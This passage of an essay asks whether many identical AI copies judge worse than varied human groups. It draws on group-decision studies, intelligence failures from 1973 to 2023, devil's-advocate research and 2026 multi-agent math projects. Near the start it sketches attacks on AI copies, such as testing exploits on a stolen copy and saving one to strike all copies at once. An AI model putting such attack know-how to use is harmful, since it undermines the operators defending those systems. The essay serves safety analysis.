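Modern operating systems add a limited kind of variety by loading the parts of a program at random places in memory, so an attack that relies on exact locations will usually crash the program on the next machine instead of taking control. An operator could similarly vary the copies' instructions, tools and time to think. This should work against attacks that depend on a precise setup, such as a particular wording. It works less well against a flaw in judgment, and an attacker can test against many setups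 to find an approach that works on most of them. The original ring attack, for instance, worked on KataGo at very different search settings.

Most organizations still run identical software despite the warnings, because supporting several systems is expensive and many people find and fix the flaws in a widely used one. Organizations can also usually recover from an attack, since attacks on office computers rarely destroy the backups, and most attackers want money and don't care about disabling every machine at once. The comparison with software is reassuring for AI copies doing commercial work, but much less so for copies fighting an opponent who would save an exploit until it could be used against all of them at once.

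*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reviews nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and concludes that AI will not simply favor one side. The arguments include that attackers need only one success and can choose when to strike, and that defenders control the terrain and benefit from the time attacks take. An attacker with a copy of the defender can greatly reduce that last advantage by doing most of the slow work on the copy, before the defender has any reason to look for an attack.

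## Whether human groups correct their own errors

Varied judgment gives human groups an advantage over identical AI copies only if the groups use it well. Eight committee members with different educations and careers may still discuss only what they all already know, or settle on whatever most of them believed at the start. In decades of studies, psychologists have found large, repeatable failures in such groups, along with some conditions under which members do correct one another.

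### Facts that only one member knows

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked 228 American students in groups of four to choose a student body president from three invented candidates, each described by 16 facts. Candidate A was the best, with eight strengths, while B and C had four each. In some groups, every member read all the facts. In the others, each member read all four of A's drawbacks but only two of A's strengths, so another candidate looked better. The four members together still had every fact, so a group that pooled its facts would have seen that A was best. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

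Of the 18 groups in which every member had all the facts, 83 percent chose A, compared with 18 percent of the 38 groups in which the facts were divided among members. Discussion sometimes made matters worse. In one version of the experiment, 61 percent of students preferred B before they talked and 75 percent did afterward. After the discussions, students remembered more of the facts that favored the winner, and they had known most of those facts from the start. The seven groups that chose A despite the divided facts each happened to begin with at least two members who preferred it.

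Later experiments confirmed the pattern. In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles, covering more than 3,000 groups. Groups whose information was divided among their members were about eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had full information. In *Information pooling* (1998), Winquist and Larson asked groups of three to decide which of two professors had won a nomination for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

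The experimenters divided the facts to mislead, and on an ordinary committee each member's partial knowledge will more often point to the right answer. Still, the experiments show a weakness in human groups. Members can't recite everything they have read, and each tends to argue for a favorite. Copies can largely avoid this weakness by giving one another their complete files.

### Seeing other people's answers

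Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as how many murders took place in Switzerland in 2006, and paid them for accuracy (*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, 2011). The students sat in sessions of twelve and guessed five times on each question. Between rounds, they saw the other members' guesses or the average guess on some questions, and no information about others' guesses on the rest.

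Seeing other members' guesses sharply narrowed the spread within a group but did not significantly reduce the group's error. A group's error equals its members' average error minus the diversity of their guesses, so with less diversity and nearly the same group error, the members must have become more accurate on average. They also grew more confident. Someone who consulted all twelve would have heard near agreement on a number that was often well off, with the truth toward the edge of the range.

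The students also shared errors before seeing anyone else's guess. On all six questions, the geometric mean of their first guesses was 12 to 55 percent too low.

Copies behave much like Lorenz's students. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let teams of copies discuss their estimates for three rounds, the spread of estimates within the typical team fell by 93 percent, but the error its members shared changed by less than 1 percent. Copies that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much as those that held discussions.

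Discussion can help human groups correct their errors. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, put eight questions to a live audience of 5,180 people, including the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then had a minute each to agree on answers to four of them. The average of four groups' answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 individual first guesses. On the questions the groups had not discussed, a second round of guesses reduced the crowd's error by less than 3 percent, so the gain came from the discussion rather than from guessing a second time.

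The most likely reason for the difference is that Lorenz's students saw only numbers, whereas Navajas's audience could give reasons. Someone who hears "a floor is about three meters, and it must be as tall as a hundred floors" can check each step, which they can't do with a number alone. When Navajas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 people in a laboratory, the participants rated sharing arguments and reasoning together as the main way they had reached agreement.

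Seeing other people's answers sometimes helps. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people. Whether influence made a crowd more accurate depended on how the members' first guesses were distributed and how much a few central members dominated the network. An organizer usually can't know the distribution of errors in advance, so no network is safe for every question.

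### Independent people who fail together

Keeping people apart does not make their errors independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986. Engineers had hoped to make critical software safe by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output, assuming the teams would make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each work alone from the same specification to write a program that decided whether a simple missile defense system should fire. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs.

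Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and programs with quite different mistakes could still fail on the same unusual input.

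The experiment refuted the independence assumption, which is what it is usually cited for, but it also shows that even imperfect variety greatly reduces errors. Over all possible trios of the 27 programs, a majority vote was wrong on an average of about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about one in a million, and with three copies of one program it would have stayed at about 700.

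Professional forecasters also err together. Zidong An, João Jalles and Prakash Loungani studied 153 recessions in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014, and found that the average private-sector forecast had predicted only five of them by April of the year before. The forecasters worked for rival banks and institutes that would have gained by correctly predicting a recession that others missed. But they read the same statistics and used similar models, and an economist who misses a recession along with everyone else keeps their reputation. Some of these recessions may have been impossible to foresee, however varied the forecasters' judgment.

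The correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters' errors therefore depend on who the forecasters are, what they read and which questions they face.

### When groups do correct their members

A well-known puzzle uses four cards, such as A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but most people pick A alone or A and 4. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) found that 9 percent of students working alone solved it, compared with 75 percent of groups of five or six. Some groups solved it even though no member had done so alone.

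In 2006, Patrick Laughlin and colleagues set a harder test that asked students to work out a code that replaced digits with letters. Groups of three, four or five did better than the best of an equal number of people working separately. The groups could not have done this just by relying on their best member, so the members must have built on one another's ideas.

Groups do well at such problems because whoever sees the answer can show the others that it is right. Even believing that a proof exists helps. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), Stasser and Dennis Stewart had students discuss a murder mystery in which some clues were known to only one member. Groups that believed they had enough evidence to solve the case were more likely to name the murderer than groups that believed they had to judge from insufficient evidence.

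People therefore correct one another best on the tasks where copies also least need varied judgment, because a proof that persuades a doubtful colleague will usually also pass a mechanical check. Few strategic decisions allow such proof. A general who thinks the enemy will cross the river can't demonstrate it to a skeptical staff, and without a demonstration human groups tend to adopt whichever view had the most support at the start.

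Forecasting teams are the best evidence that people can do better than that on uncertain questions. Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of political and economic events. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who led the winning project, randomly assigned some volunteers to online teams and advised them on how to question one another's reasoning without being rude or too agreeable. After a year, the teams were 23 percent more accurate than people working alone, according to Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* (2015).

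Ville Satopää, Marat Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers examined where such gains came from in *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021). In their model, bias is a consistent error, such as putting every probability ten points too high. Information is how much the forecasts vary with what later happens, and noise is how much they vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as reading too much into a dramatic headline. They estimated all three for forecasters who had received training, worked in teams or earned a place among the most accurate. Every group improved largely by becoming less noisy, which accounted for roughly half of the gain, and the rest came from less bias and more information.

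An operator can reduce random variation by averaging many copies, but averaging doesn't remove a habit that every copy shares, such as reading too much into the same kind of headline. Satopää and colleagues' definition of noise includes both, because it covers any movement in a forecast that is unrelated to the outcome. A human teammate who has seen many such headlines come to nothing might object. The tournament data can't show how much of the teams' gain came from objections like this and how much came from pooling scattered guesses, which copies could match.

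### People and models on the same questions

The comparisons so far measure human groups against independent judgment or against individuals. A few researchers have asked people and language models the same questions, and most have found that the models' answers vary less.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from different developers. In one test, respondents listed unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a fork. In another, they wrote a chain of words, each the next to come to mind. In the third, they named ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. Software converted each respondent's answers into numbers representing their meaning and measured the distance between every pair of respondents. A distance of 0 means two sets of answers have the same meaning, and a larger distance means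 they have less in common.

| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Uses, one-word answers only | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Uses, models told to be as bold as possible | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Chain of words | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Individually, the models were about as original as the people, and slightly more so on two of the three tests, so someone who consulted one model would have had no reason to suspect that the others would offer nearly the same ideas. Comparing only one-word answers removed most differences of style and about half of the gap in variety between the people and the models. Five models from Meta's Llama family differed from one another about as much as models from different companies did, which fits the earlier evidence that company names are a poor guide to variety.

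In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) found a less consistent pattern when they asked 26 models and 500 people about legal standards, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home. The models and about half of the people judged what was reasonable, and the other people judged what was ideal. The spread of the models' answers differed significantly from that of people's on 20 of 25 questions, and it was usually narrower. On the landlord question, for example, most models answered 24 hours. But the models disagreed more than people did on a few questions. When asked how long a government may detain an immigrant before deportation, the models gave a median of 90 days and the people gave a median of 10. The typical answer was 60 days from the median among the models and 8 days from it among the people.

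Neither experiment measured errors, since an unusual use for a fork isn't more correct than a common one and the law has no single right number of days. Crowds that disagree more are not always more accurate. Douven cites forecasting data in which crowds with more widely spread forecasts had larger errors. The two experiments show that people offer a group more alternatives to choose from, which matters for finding a plan nobody else would think of, but they don't show that people choose better.

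*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) measured whether judgments were correct. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about obscure scientific and technical subjects, and a judge decided which claim was true. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the subject, and the researchers wrote matching true and false beliefs into most of the AI judges' instructions.

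People working alone improved their accuracy from 41 to 58 percent after reading a debate. When the researchers combined people's judgments by a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 46 to 65 percent. People who then met in small groups were right 63 percent of the time before the discussion and 62 percent after it. On these questions, people benefited from combining their separate judgments but not from correcting one another in conversation.

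Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed the same debates, and their accuracy fell from 51 to 48 percent, which may be due to chance. Panels that drew on five different models and gave members varied personas improved from 58 to 64 percent. The mixed panels seem to have improved because their minority members changed their minds more often when they were wrong than when they were right. They abandoned wrong answers 28 percent of the time and right answers 11 percent of the time. Among the identical copies, minority members abandoned wrong answers 9 percent of the time and right answers 17 percent of the time.

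This result is partly artificial, because Carro and colleagues planted the beliefs that the copies argued from, and the members of the mixed panels differed in both model and persona. The comparison still complicates the usual contrast, because the mixed panels gained from discussion while the people, who presumably differed from one another far more, did not.

Forecasting gives a rougher comparison. On 414 questions that Spiro judged free of leaked answers, the Metaculus crowd had a mean squared error of 0.10, compared with 0.21 for the best of three older models. But the crowd could follow the news, while the models saw only each question's title and background. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues found in 2024 that the average forecasts of twelve models were statistically indistinguishable from those of a crowd of 925 people on 31 questions, though with so few questions, a sizable difference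 could go undetected.

People and models may also share errors with each other. Spiro compared how far the human crowd and the models leaned toward yes or no on five topics. For questions settled before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when few forecasters could have consulted a model, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.87. Models learn from human writing, so they could easily have absorbed its biases. But the resemblance disappeared in the 60 later questions, and five topics are too few to be sure. If the resemblance is real, a human reviewer would miss some of the same things a model misses.

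### Many teams, and teams over time

Most of these experiments concern a single group that meets once, and human diversity looks unimpressive at that scale. Differences between groups look more useful. In Navajas and colleagues' audience, discussion made guesses more alike within each group but more different between groups. When the researchers averaged the revised guesses of people who each came from a different group, the error was 26 percent lower than when they averaged the same number of people from fewer groups, because the groups had made different mistakes that partly canceled.

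Suppose that 20 percent of the variance in people's errors is common to everyone, 30 percent is common to the members of one institution, and 50 percent is personal. Averaging judgments within one institution, however large, reduces only the personal part, so the result is at most as accurate as the average of two independent judgments. Averaging across ten large institutions also cuts the institutional part to a tenth, which makes the result more accurate than the average of four independent judgments. A second organization staffed with the same AI copies would not add this variety unless its instructions, tools or records led the copies to reason differently.

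Rival institutions usually act on their separate opinions rather than averaging them, and errors are corrected through the results. If one bank fails because it misjudged the housing market, its customers and staff move to a bank that didn't. This is slow and wasteful, but nobody has to win an argument or recognize the error in advance. It fails when the rivals have all copied the same practice, as the economists' forecasts suggest they often do.

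Human groups also gain variety over time, as people retire or die and others replace them. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research. Afterward, the scientists' collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published more. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The stars' presence had apparently kept rival ideas out, although nobody had forbidden them. A frozen model has no such turnover. Its developer can release a new version, but that version will have learned from much of the same text, and it will replace every copy at once.

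These slower forms of correction help more in long contests than in short ones. A cabinet with a weekend to answer an ultimatum is one small group, prone to the usual errors of small groups, and copies that share complete notes and average out their random errors might well decide better. In a struggle lasting years, many governments, armies and companies would each try something different against the copies, and one of them might find a weakness the others had missed. The others would benefit only if they survived long enough to learn of it and were willing to imitate a rival.

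## Intelligence failures and official dissent

Governments employ many analysts, often in separate agencies, partly so that one will notice what another has missed. Official inquiries have described several cases in which nearly all the analysts made the same mistake. These cases resemble strategic competition more than laboratory experiments do, because in some an enemy was trying to deceive the analysts.

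### Israel in 1973

On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel on the holy day of Yom Kippur, although Israeli intelligence had seen their armies gathering. The Agranat Commission (1974), a state inquiry, blamed an assumption that analysts called "the conception". They believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to disable Israel's main airfields, and that Syria would not launch a full attack without Egypt. Egypt lacked the air power, so the analysts expected no war. But Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had chosen to fight a limited war under cover of anti-aircraft missiles, and no longer needed the aircraft.

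Analysts fitted new evidence to the conception. They explained an unprecedented concentration of troops as a defensive deployment in Syria and, accepting Egypt's cover story, as a training exercise in Egypt. On October 5 they still rated the probability of war "low" or "lower than low". At about 4:30 the next morning, the director of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, warned that war would begin at 18:00, but it began at about 14:00.

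Zeira had held his post for only a year and had inherited the conception from his predecessors. His head of research testified that he had been willing to reconsider it, but the commission found that his department's assessments never departed from it. He may have been sincere, since people who share an assumption can feel open-minded without ever questioning it.

Historians disagree about whether Israeli analysts thought alike before the 1973 war. Uri Bar-Joseph, a scholar of the failure, says that many people in military intelligence warned of the danger and Zeira ignored them (quoted in Milshtein, 2026, *50 years and one day*). If so, more variety among the analysts would have done little good. The commission also noted that only one body evaluated intelligence for the whole government, so ministers saw a single assessment. *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973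 War*, in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, describes the conception as an ordinary working assumption, of the kind every analyst needs, that happened to be wrong.

Israel still won the war, though it lost many lives. It mobilized its reserves unusually quickly and stopped both invasions. A group can therefore recover from a serious shared error if enough of its strength survives the initial attack and the attack makes the error obvious.

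### Iraq's weapons in 2002

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States invaded five months later and found no such stockpiles or program. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 presidential inquiry, traces the error to a reasonable hypothesis that "hardened into a presumption". Iraq had used chemical weapons before, and after the 1991 Gulf War the agencies had discovered that its nuclear program was far larger than they had thought. The analysts were determined not to underestimate Iraq again.

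Analysts began to treat evidence against the presumption that Iraq had banned weapons programs as a sign of deception. Iraq was trying to buy aluminum tubes that could have been used in centrifuges to enrich uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but when Iraq said they were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. Army specialists advised that the tubes were too precisely made for rockets, but they didn't know the specifications of comparable Iraqi, Italian or American rocket tubes.

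The commission also describes "layering", in which analysts build one judgment on another without carrying forward the uncertainty of the first. Some chemical weapons analysts had begun to doubt that Iraq had much of a program. Then a defector code-named Curveball, who turned out to have made up his story, described mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The analysts reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical weapons too.

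Suppose a conclusion depends on three judgments in sequence, each 80 percent likely if the one before it is true. The chance that all three are true is about 51 percent. An analyst who treats the first two as settled will report 80 percent. A team of copies could make the same mistake if they treat one another's notes as established facts.

Analysts often could not tell whether several CIA reports came from several sources or one. Anyone who counts fifty agreeing copies of an AI as fifty opinions has a similar problem.

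The State Department's intelligence bureau, the Energy Department and the Air Force each dissented on some points, and the commission judged their positions at least somewhat closer to the truth than the majority's. The Energy Department employed centrifuge specialists, so some of this useful disagreement came from expertise, which an operator could give to an AI copy as reading material. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005), two CIA analysts lost their positions for "causing waves" after they questioned Curveball's reliability.

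The agencies had procedures for challenging assumptions, but the Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that nobody had used them on the question of whether Iraq had these weapons. The estimate's managers also skipped the usual review by outside experts. One manager later said the experts would only have been an "amen chorus", because nobody held a different view.

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, different agencies held different clues and failed to combine them. On Iraq, the commission wrote, "most analysts were thinking the same thing". Copies that exchange complete files would be well protected against failing to combine clues, but not against all thinking alike.

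The commission did not think perfect analysis would have uncovered the truth, since only a handful of Iraqis knew that the programs had stopped. It faulted the agencies for being too certain. More varied judgment might have led them to report greater doubt, but probably not to conclude that Iraq had no weapons.

### Israel in 2023

After 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small office to argue against the prevailing assessment. Its name, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for roughly "the opposite seems true", and English speakers call it the Devil's Advocate Unit. The Foreign Ministry also created its own research department (Jewish Virtual Library, *The Agranat Commission*). But military intelligence remained the country's leading source of national estimates, according to *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025).

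On October 7, 2023, thousands of fighters led by Hamas, which ruled Gaza, broke through the border, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israeli officials had assumed that Hamas wanted quiet. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* describes a letter in which the unit's head says he challenged that assumption four times in the three weeks before the attack. He sent notes to senior military and political decision-makers on September 21 and 26, spoke at an annual strategic assessment on September 26, and argued his case to the head of military intelligence the next day. He predicted that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because it felt threatened by Israel's improving relations with Saudi Arabia and by the recovery of its Palestinian rivals. His account mentions no reply, and the official assessment did not change.

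The unit therefore challenged the right assumption, but its warning was general. According to army investigations described by The Jerusalem Post, the chief failure was that nobody in the military, the security service or the government had considered a mass invasion. The unit's head warned that Hamas would fight, but his letter, as reported, does not describe an invasion. He also wrote it in December, after the invasion, when he had reason to emphasize what he had got right.

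A more specific warning came from a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. The sergeant disagreed sincerely, without being assigned to, but this did not guarantee that officers would listen. Shortly before the attack, the sergeant wrote to senior officers that Hamas's plan was no longer only on paper. A paper by IDA, an American defense research institute, quotes a lieutenant colonel's response to the sergeant's warnings: "It sounds imaginary to me." *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures* (Swan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the army dismissed an intelligence officer of its Gaza Division who had allegedly called such warnings "completely imaginary".

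Officers also explained away five warning signs on the night before the attack, according to Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, and the unusual quiet at the border reassured them. Bar-Joseph thinks conformity was worse than in 1973 because most of the intelligence directorate was wrong, not only its chief, which makes the analysts of 2023 more like a uniform team. The evidence is incomplete. Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, reports that Israel was still waiting for a state commission of inquiry in October 2026. Much of what the public knows comes from the army's own investigations and from leaks.

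### Groupthink and its tests

The Senate committee blamed the Iraq error on groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis made famous in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). Janis argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop weighing alternatives realistically. They keep their doubts to themselves, put pressure on anyone who objects, and take silence for consent. Groupthink in this sense is narrower than a mistake that many people share. Janis thought it was most likely in close-knit groups that are cut off from outsiders, under stress, and led by someone who makes a preference known early. His cases included the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961.

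Research has supported parts of groupthink theory better than the whole. In a 1977 laboratory experiment by Matie Flowers, groups whose leaders pushed their own solution proposed fewer alternatives and used fewer of the available facts, but cohesion made no clear difference. In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared historians' accounts of several government decisions and found that faulty procedures and structures predicted the symptoms of groupthink, while cohesion and stress did not. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller reviewed the research in 1993 and found little support for the full model. Directive leadership and the lack of a procedure for considering alternatives seem to harm decisions, but cohesion is a poor predictor of bad ones.

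The Iraq analysts do not fit Janis's description of groupthink well, because they worked in many offices and some had never met. Their error came mostly from shared history and shared sources. The distinction matters for AI copies because groupthink occurs when people suppress doubts they already have. If none of the copies has doubts, a friendlier leader or a secret ballot will not uncover any.

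Language models can also abandon a sound position under social pressure. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studied agents that gave up their original answer to join a majority. In three of four models, the agents' internal activity still represented the premise behind the original answer. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) reports that when agents in a debate were too agreeable, they often settled on an answer before reaching the right one, and could end up less accurate than a single agent. An operator can preserve disagreement by recording each copy's answer before any of them reads the others'. This takes almost no effort with copies, whereas an organization of people can rarely stop its members from learning what the boss thinks.

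### Devil's advocates and red teams

The Catholic Church once appointed an official, the devil's advocate, to argue against making someone a saint. In the modern version, one member of a group criticizes the leading proposal whatever they believe. A related technique, dialectical inquiry, requires a complete rival plan built on opposite assumptions. A red team plays the opponent, either by planning how an enemy would respond or by attacking a system.

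Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than following an expert's recommendation, while dialectical inquiry showed no reliable advantage over following the expert. Most of the experiments gave people a written business problem and a critique of a plan, so they show that a good critique helps people who are willing to read it.

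Sincere dissent seems to help more than an assigned devil's advocate. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared the two and found that groups with a sincere dissenter thought of more original solutions, even when the devil's advocate was known to hold the assigned view. In a related experiment, people who heard an assigned advocate tended to think of more reasons for the position they already held.

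There is a rational reason to discount assigned dissent. Suppose a plan has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. A colleague objects to 60 percent of wrong plans and 10 percent of sound ones. Her objection then raises the chance that the plan is wrong from 20 to 60 percent, before anyone has heard her reasons:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

An official devil's advocate objects to every plan, so his objection alone is not evidence against a particular one. Only his arguments can change anyone's mind, and listeners must judge them with the same assumptions that led them to the plan. The political scientist Richard Betts warned in 1978 that officials would come to treat a permanent devil's advocate as a formality. The head of Ipcha Mistabra, the devil's advocate unit in Israeli military intelligence, may have been treated this way in September 2023, although his warnings could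 also have failed because they lacked specific evidence.

Assigned devil's advocates also often have no real dissenting view, and they risk exclusion when they challenge powerful colleagues, according to research reviewed in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026). After the Iraq failure, the CIA's acting director said the agency would add a devil's advocate review to every future national estimate (Toledo Blade, 2004). The WMD Commission supported such reviews but thought them "at best, an incomplete solution". It wanted analysts to test alternative explanations for each piece of evidence as it arrived, because by the time a critic sees a finished judgment, its assumptions have already shaped all the analysis behind it.

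Red teams have an advantage over devil's advocates when they can demonstrate a weakness. In Millennium Challenge, a large American military exercise in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger to avoid electronic surveillance, then used missiles and small boats to sink much of the American fleet in the simulation. Nobody had to judge whether his argument was plausible, because the ships had sunk under the exercise's own rules. The organizers then refloated the ships and restricted what he could do, so even a demonstration does not ensure that an organization will learn from it.

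A red team also needs different habits from the side it attacks. In 1976 the CIA opened its estimates of Soviet strength to Team B, a panel of outside critics, and the WMD Commission faulted the panel for only taking a harder line than the agency. A red team made of copies may instead overlook whatever the planners overlooked, as the Go adversary built from KataGo's own weights apparently did.

### A copy told to disagree

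An AI devil's advocate avoids some human handicaps because it has no career to protect and can repeat an unpopular argument without losing friends. Most experiments have put such an advocate in a group of people, with mixed results.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three people a hidden-profile task with three job candidates. In some groups, OpenAI's GPT-5 summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate by suggesting an alternative when the group seemed to agree too soon. GPT-5 was not told which candidate was best. With this help, 56.5 percent of groups unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 32.6 percent without it. The study did not test the devil's advocate messages separately, so the gain may have come from the summaries or the prompts.

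The task was also easier than the intelligence cases in one respect, because each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the groups started with disagreement rather than one shared wrong belief. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reported a weaker effect in a larger experiment with 281 groups and an older model. An AI facilitator got people to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly changed their final decisions.

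Lee and colleagues studied 24 groups in which three "senior" members outnumbered one "junior" member. An AI that raised counterarguments at regular intervals improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. When it also presented the junior member's private objections as its own, that member took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an AI advocate made one junior participant feel less alone, but its effect on decisions was subtle. Another participant thought it wasn't worth the extra effort if the outcome would be the same.

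None of these experiments tests a copy that has to dissent among copies of itself. Such a copy would at least keep up the role. In *When Roles Fail* (2026), a model told to defend a political statement often stopped defending it when a fact contradicted it, while a model told to criticize mostly kept criticizing even when the facts supported the statement. Developers can also tell a model to object to everything. One prompt in *RedDebate* (2025) tells an agent to disagree with the others' responses whether or not they are correct. Like the official advocate above, a copy that follows this instruction objects either way, so only the content of its objection can be informative.

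The operator could hide the instruction from the other copies so that they thought the objection was sincere. This would be difficult in an office, where colleagues know who has the job, but easy with copies. The copies might then take the argument more seriously, as people did with Nemeth's sincere dissenters. But in the example above, they would also raise their estimate of the chance that the plan was wrong to 60 percent when the chance was still 20 percent, and they would abandon many sound plans.

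Getting useful objections from a copy assigned to dissent is the harder problem. A model that overlooks the possibility of an invasion when it assesses Hamas may also overlook it when told to criticize the assessment. If it does suggest an invasion, the other copies may find the idea as far-fetched as the lieutenant colonel found the sergeant's warning. In the nearest published test, Jin and colleagues' procedure with rival answers let fewer errors through but did not make the copies' revised answers more accurate.

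A human colleague could do better than the copy on both counts if she has different experience and the group listens to her. The Israeli and American cases suggest that these two conditions are often not met together, because the people with the most unusual views tend to be junior or from another agency, and the group has the least reason to trust them.

Copies could have an advantage in following up objections. An operator could have a hundred copies each write a case against the plan, then ask what evidence would distinguish each case from the accepted view. The Agranat Commission criticized Zeira for not using additional means of collection that might have revealed important information. Ordering another look takes much less open-mindedness than changing an assessment, and an advocate who had only persuaded Zeira to use those means would have achieved a great deal, even if he still believed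 in the conception.

### What the case histories leave out

Governments appoint commissions to investigate disasters, but not cases where analysts correctly predicted that nothing would happen, and they may keep their success secret when they prevent an attack. The investigated cases therefore show how shared errors lead to failure, but not how often groups with shared assumptions fail or whether more varied groups fail less.

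In the spring of 1973, Israel's chief of staff feared an attack and put the army on alert. Zeira judged war unlikely, and no war came. This made Zeira more credible in October, although nobody could be sure whether the alert had discouraged Egypt. An inquiry into the episode might well have praised the conception and criticized the chief of staff for wasting money.

Missed warnings are also easier to find after a disaster. An office that always argues for the opposite view will have warned before every surprise, but also before many weeks when nothing happened. To judge Ipcha Mistabra, one would need to know how often it predicted trouble that never came, and the public record does not include those predictions.

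Some near misses are discovered only by accident. The Jerusalem Post reports that Hamas came close to a mass invasion in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023. Israeli intelligence learned this only during the war, from captured documents and prisoners. Until then, each of those periods had seemed to confirm the assumption about Hamas.

Even a complete record might not show which kind of group is safer, because major attacks are rare. Suppose a uniform service misses one attack in 20 and a varied one misses one in 40. Over ten attacks, the uniform service would have a 60 percent chance of missing none, and the varied one a 78 percent chance.

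Warning errors are easier to measure in AI copies than in human analysts, because an operator can give the same model thousands of crises, including ones that end without an attack, and count both the attacks it misses and its false alarms. The crises would have to be invented or very recent, since a model that has read about the 1973 war already knows that the Egyptian exercise was cover for an attack.

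## Large teams of copies at work in 2026

In 2026, AI companies assigned hundreds or thousands of agents to single projects. An agent here is a copy that can use tools to do things like run programs and edit files, and can work for hours without a person's help. The most impressive results came in mathematics, where a computer could check the work.

### Three mathematical projects

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they do when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and explains how a team of agents found the proof.

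OpenAI's agents all ran on the same unreleased model, though the company moved them to a further-trained version partway through. On the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups had to prove that fluid flow always stays smooth and others that it can break down, so some would be working toward the right answer even if the copies shared a wrong hunch. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity (internal friction), OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas and share them with the groups.

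The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. The agents had the same weights but different instructions, and people decided how the instructions varied. A single successful run can't show whether 10,000 copies with identical instructions would also have found the proof.

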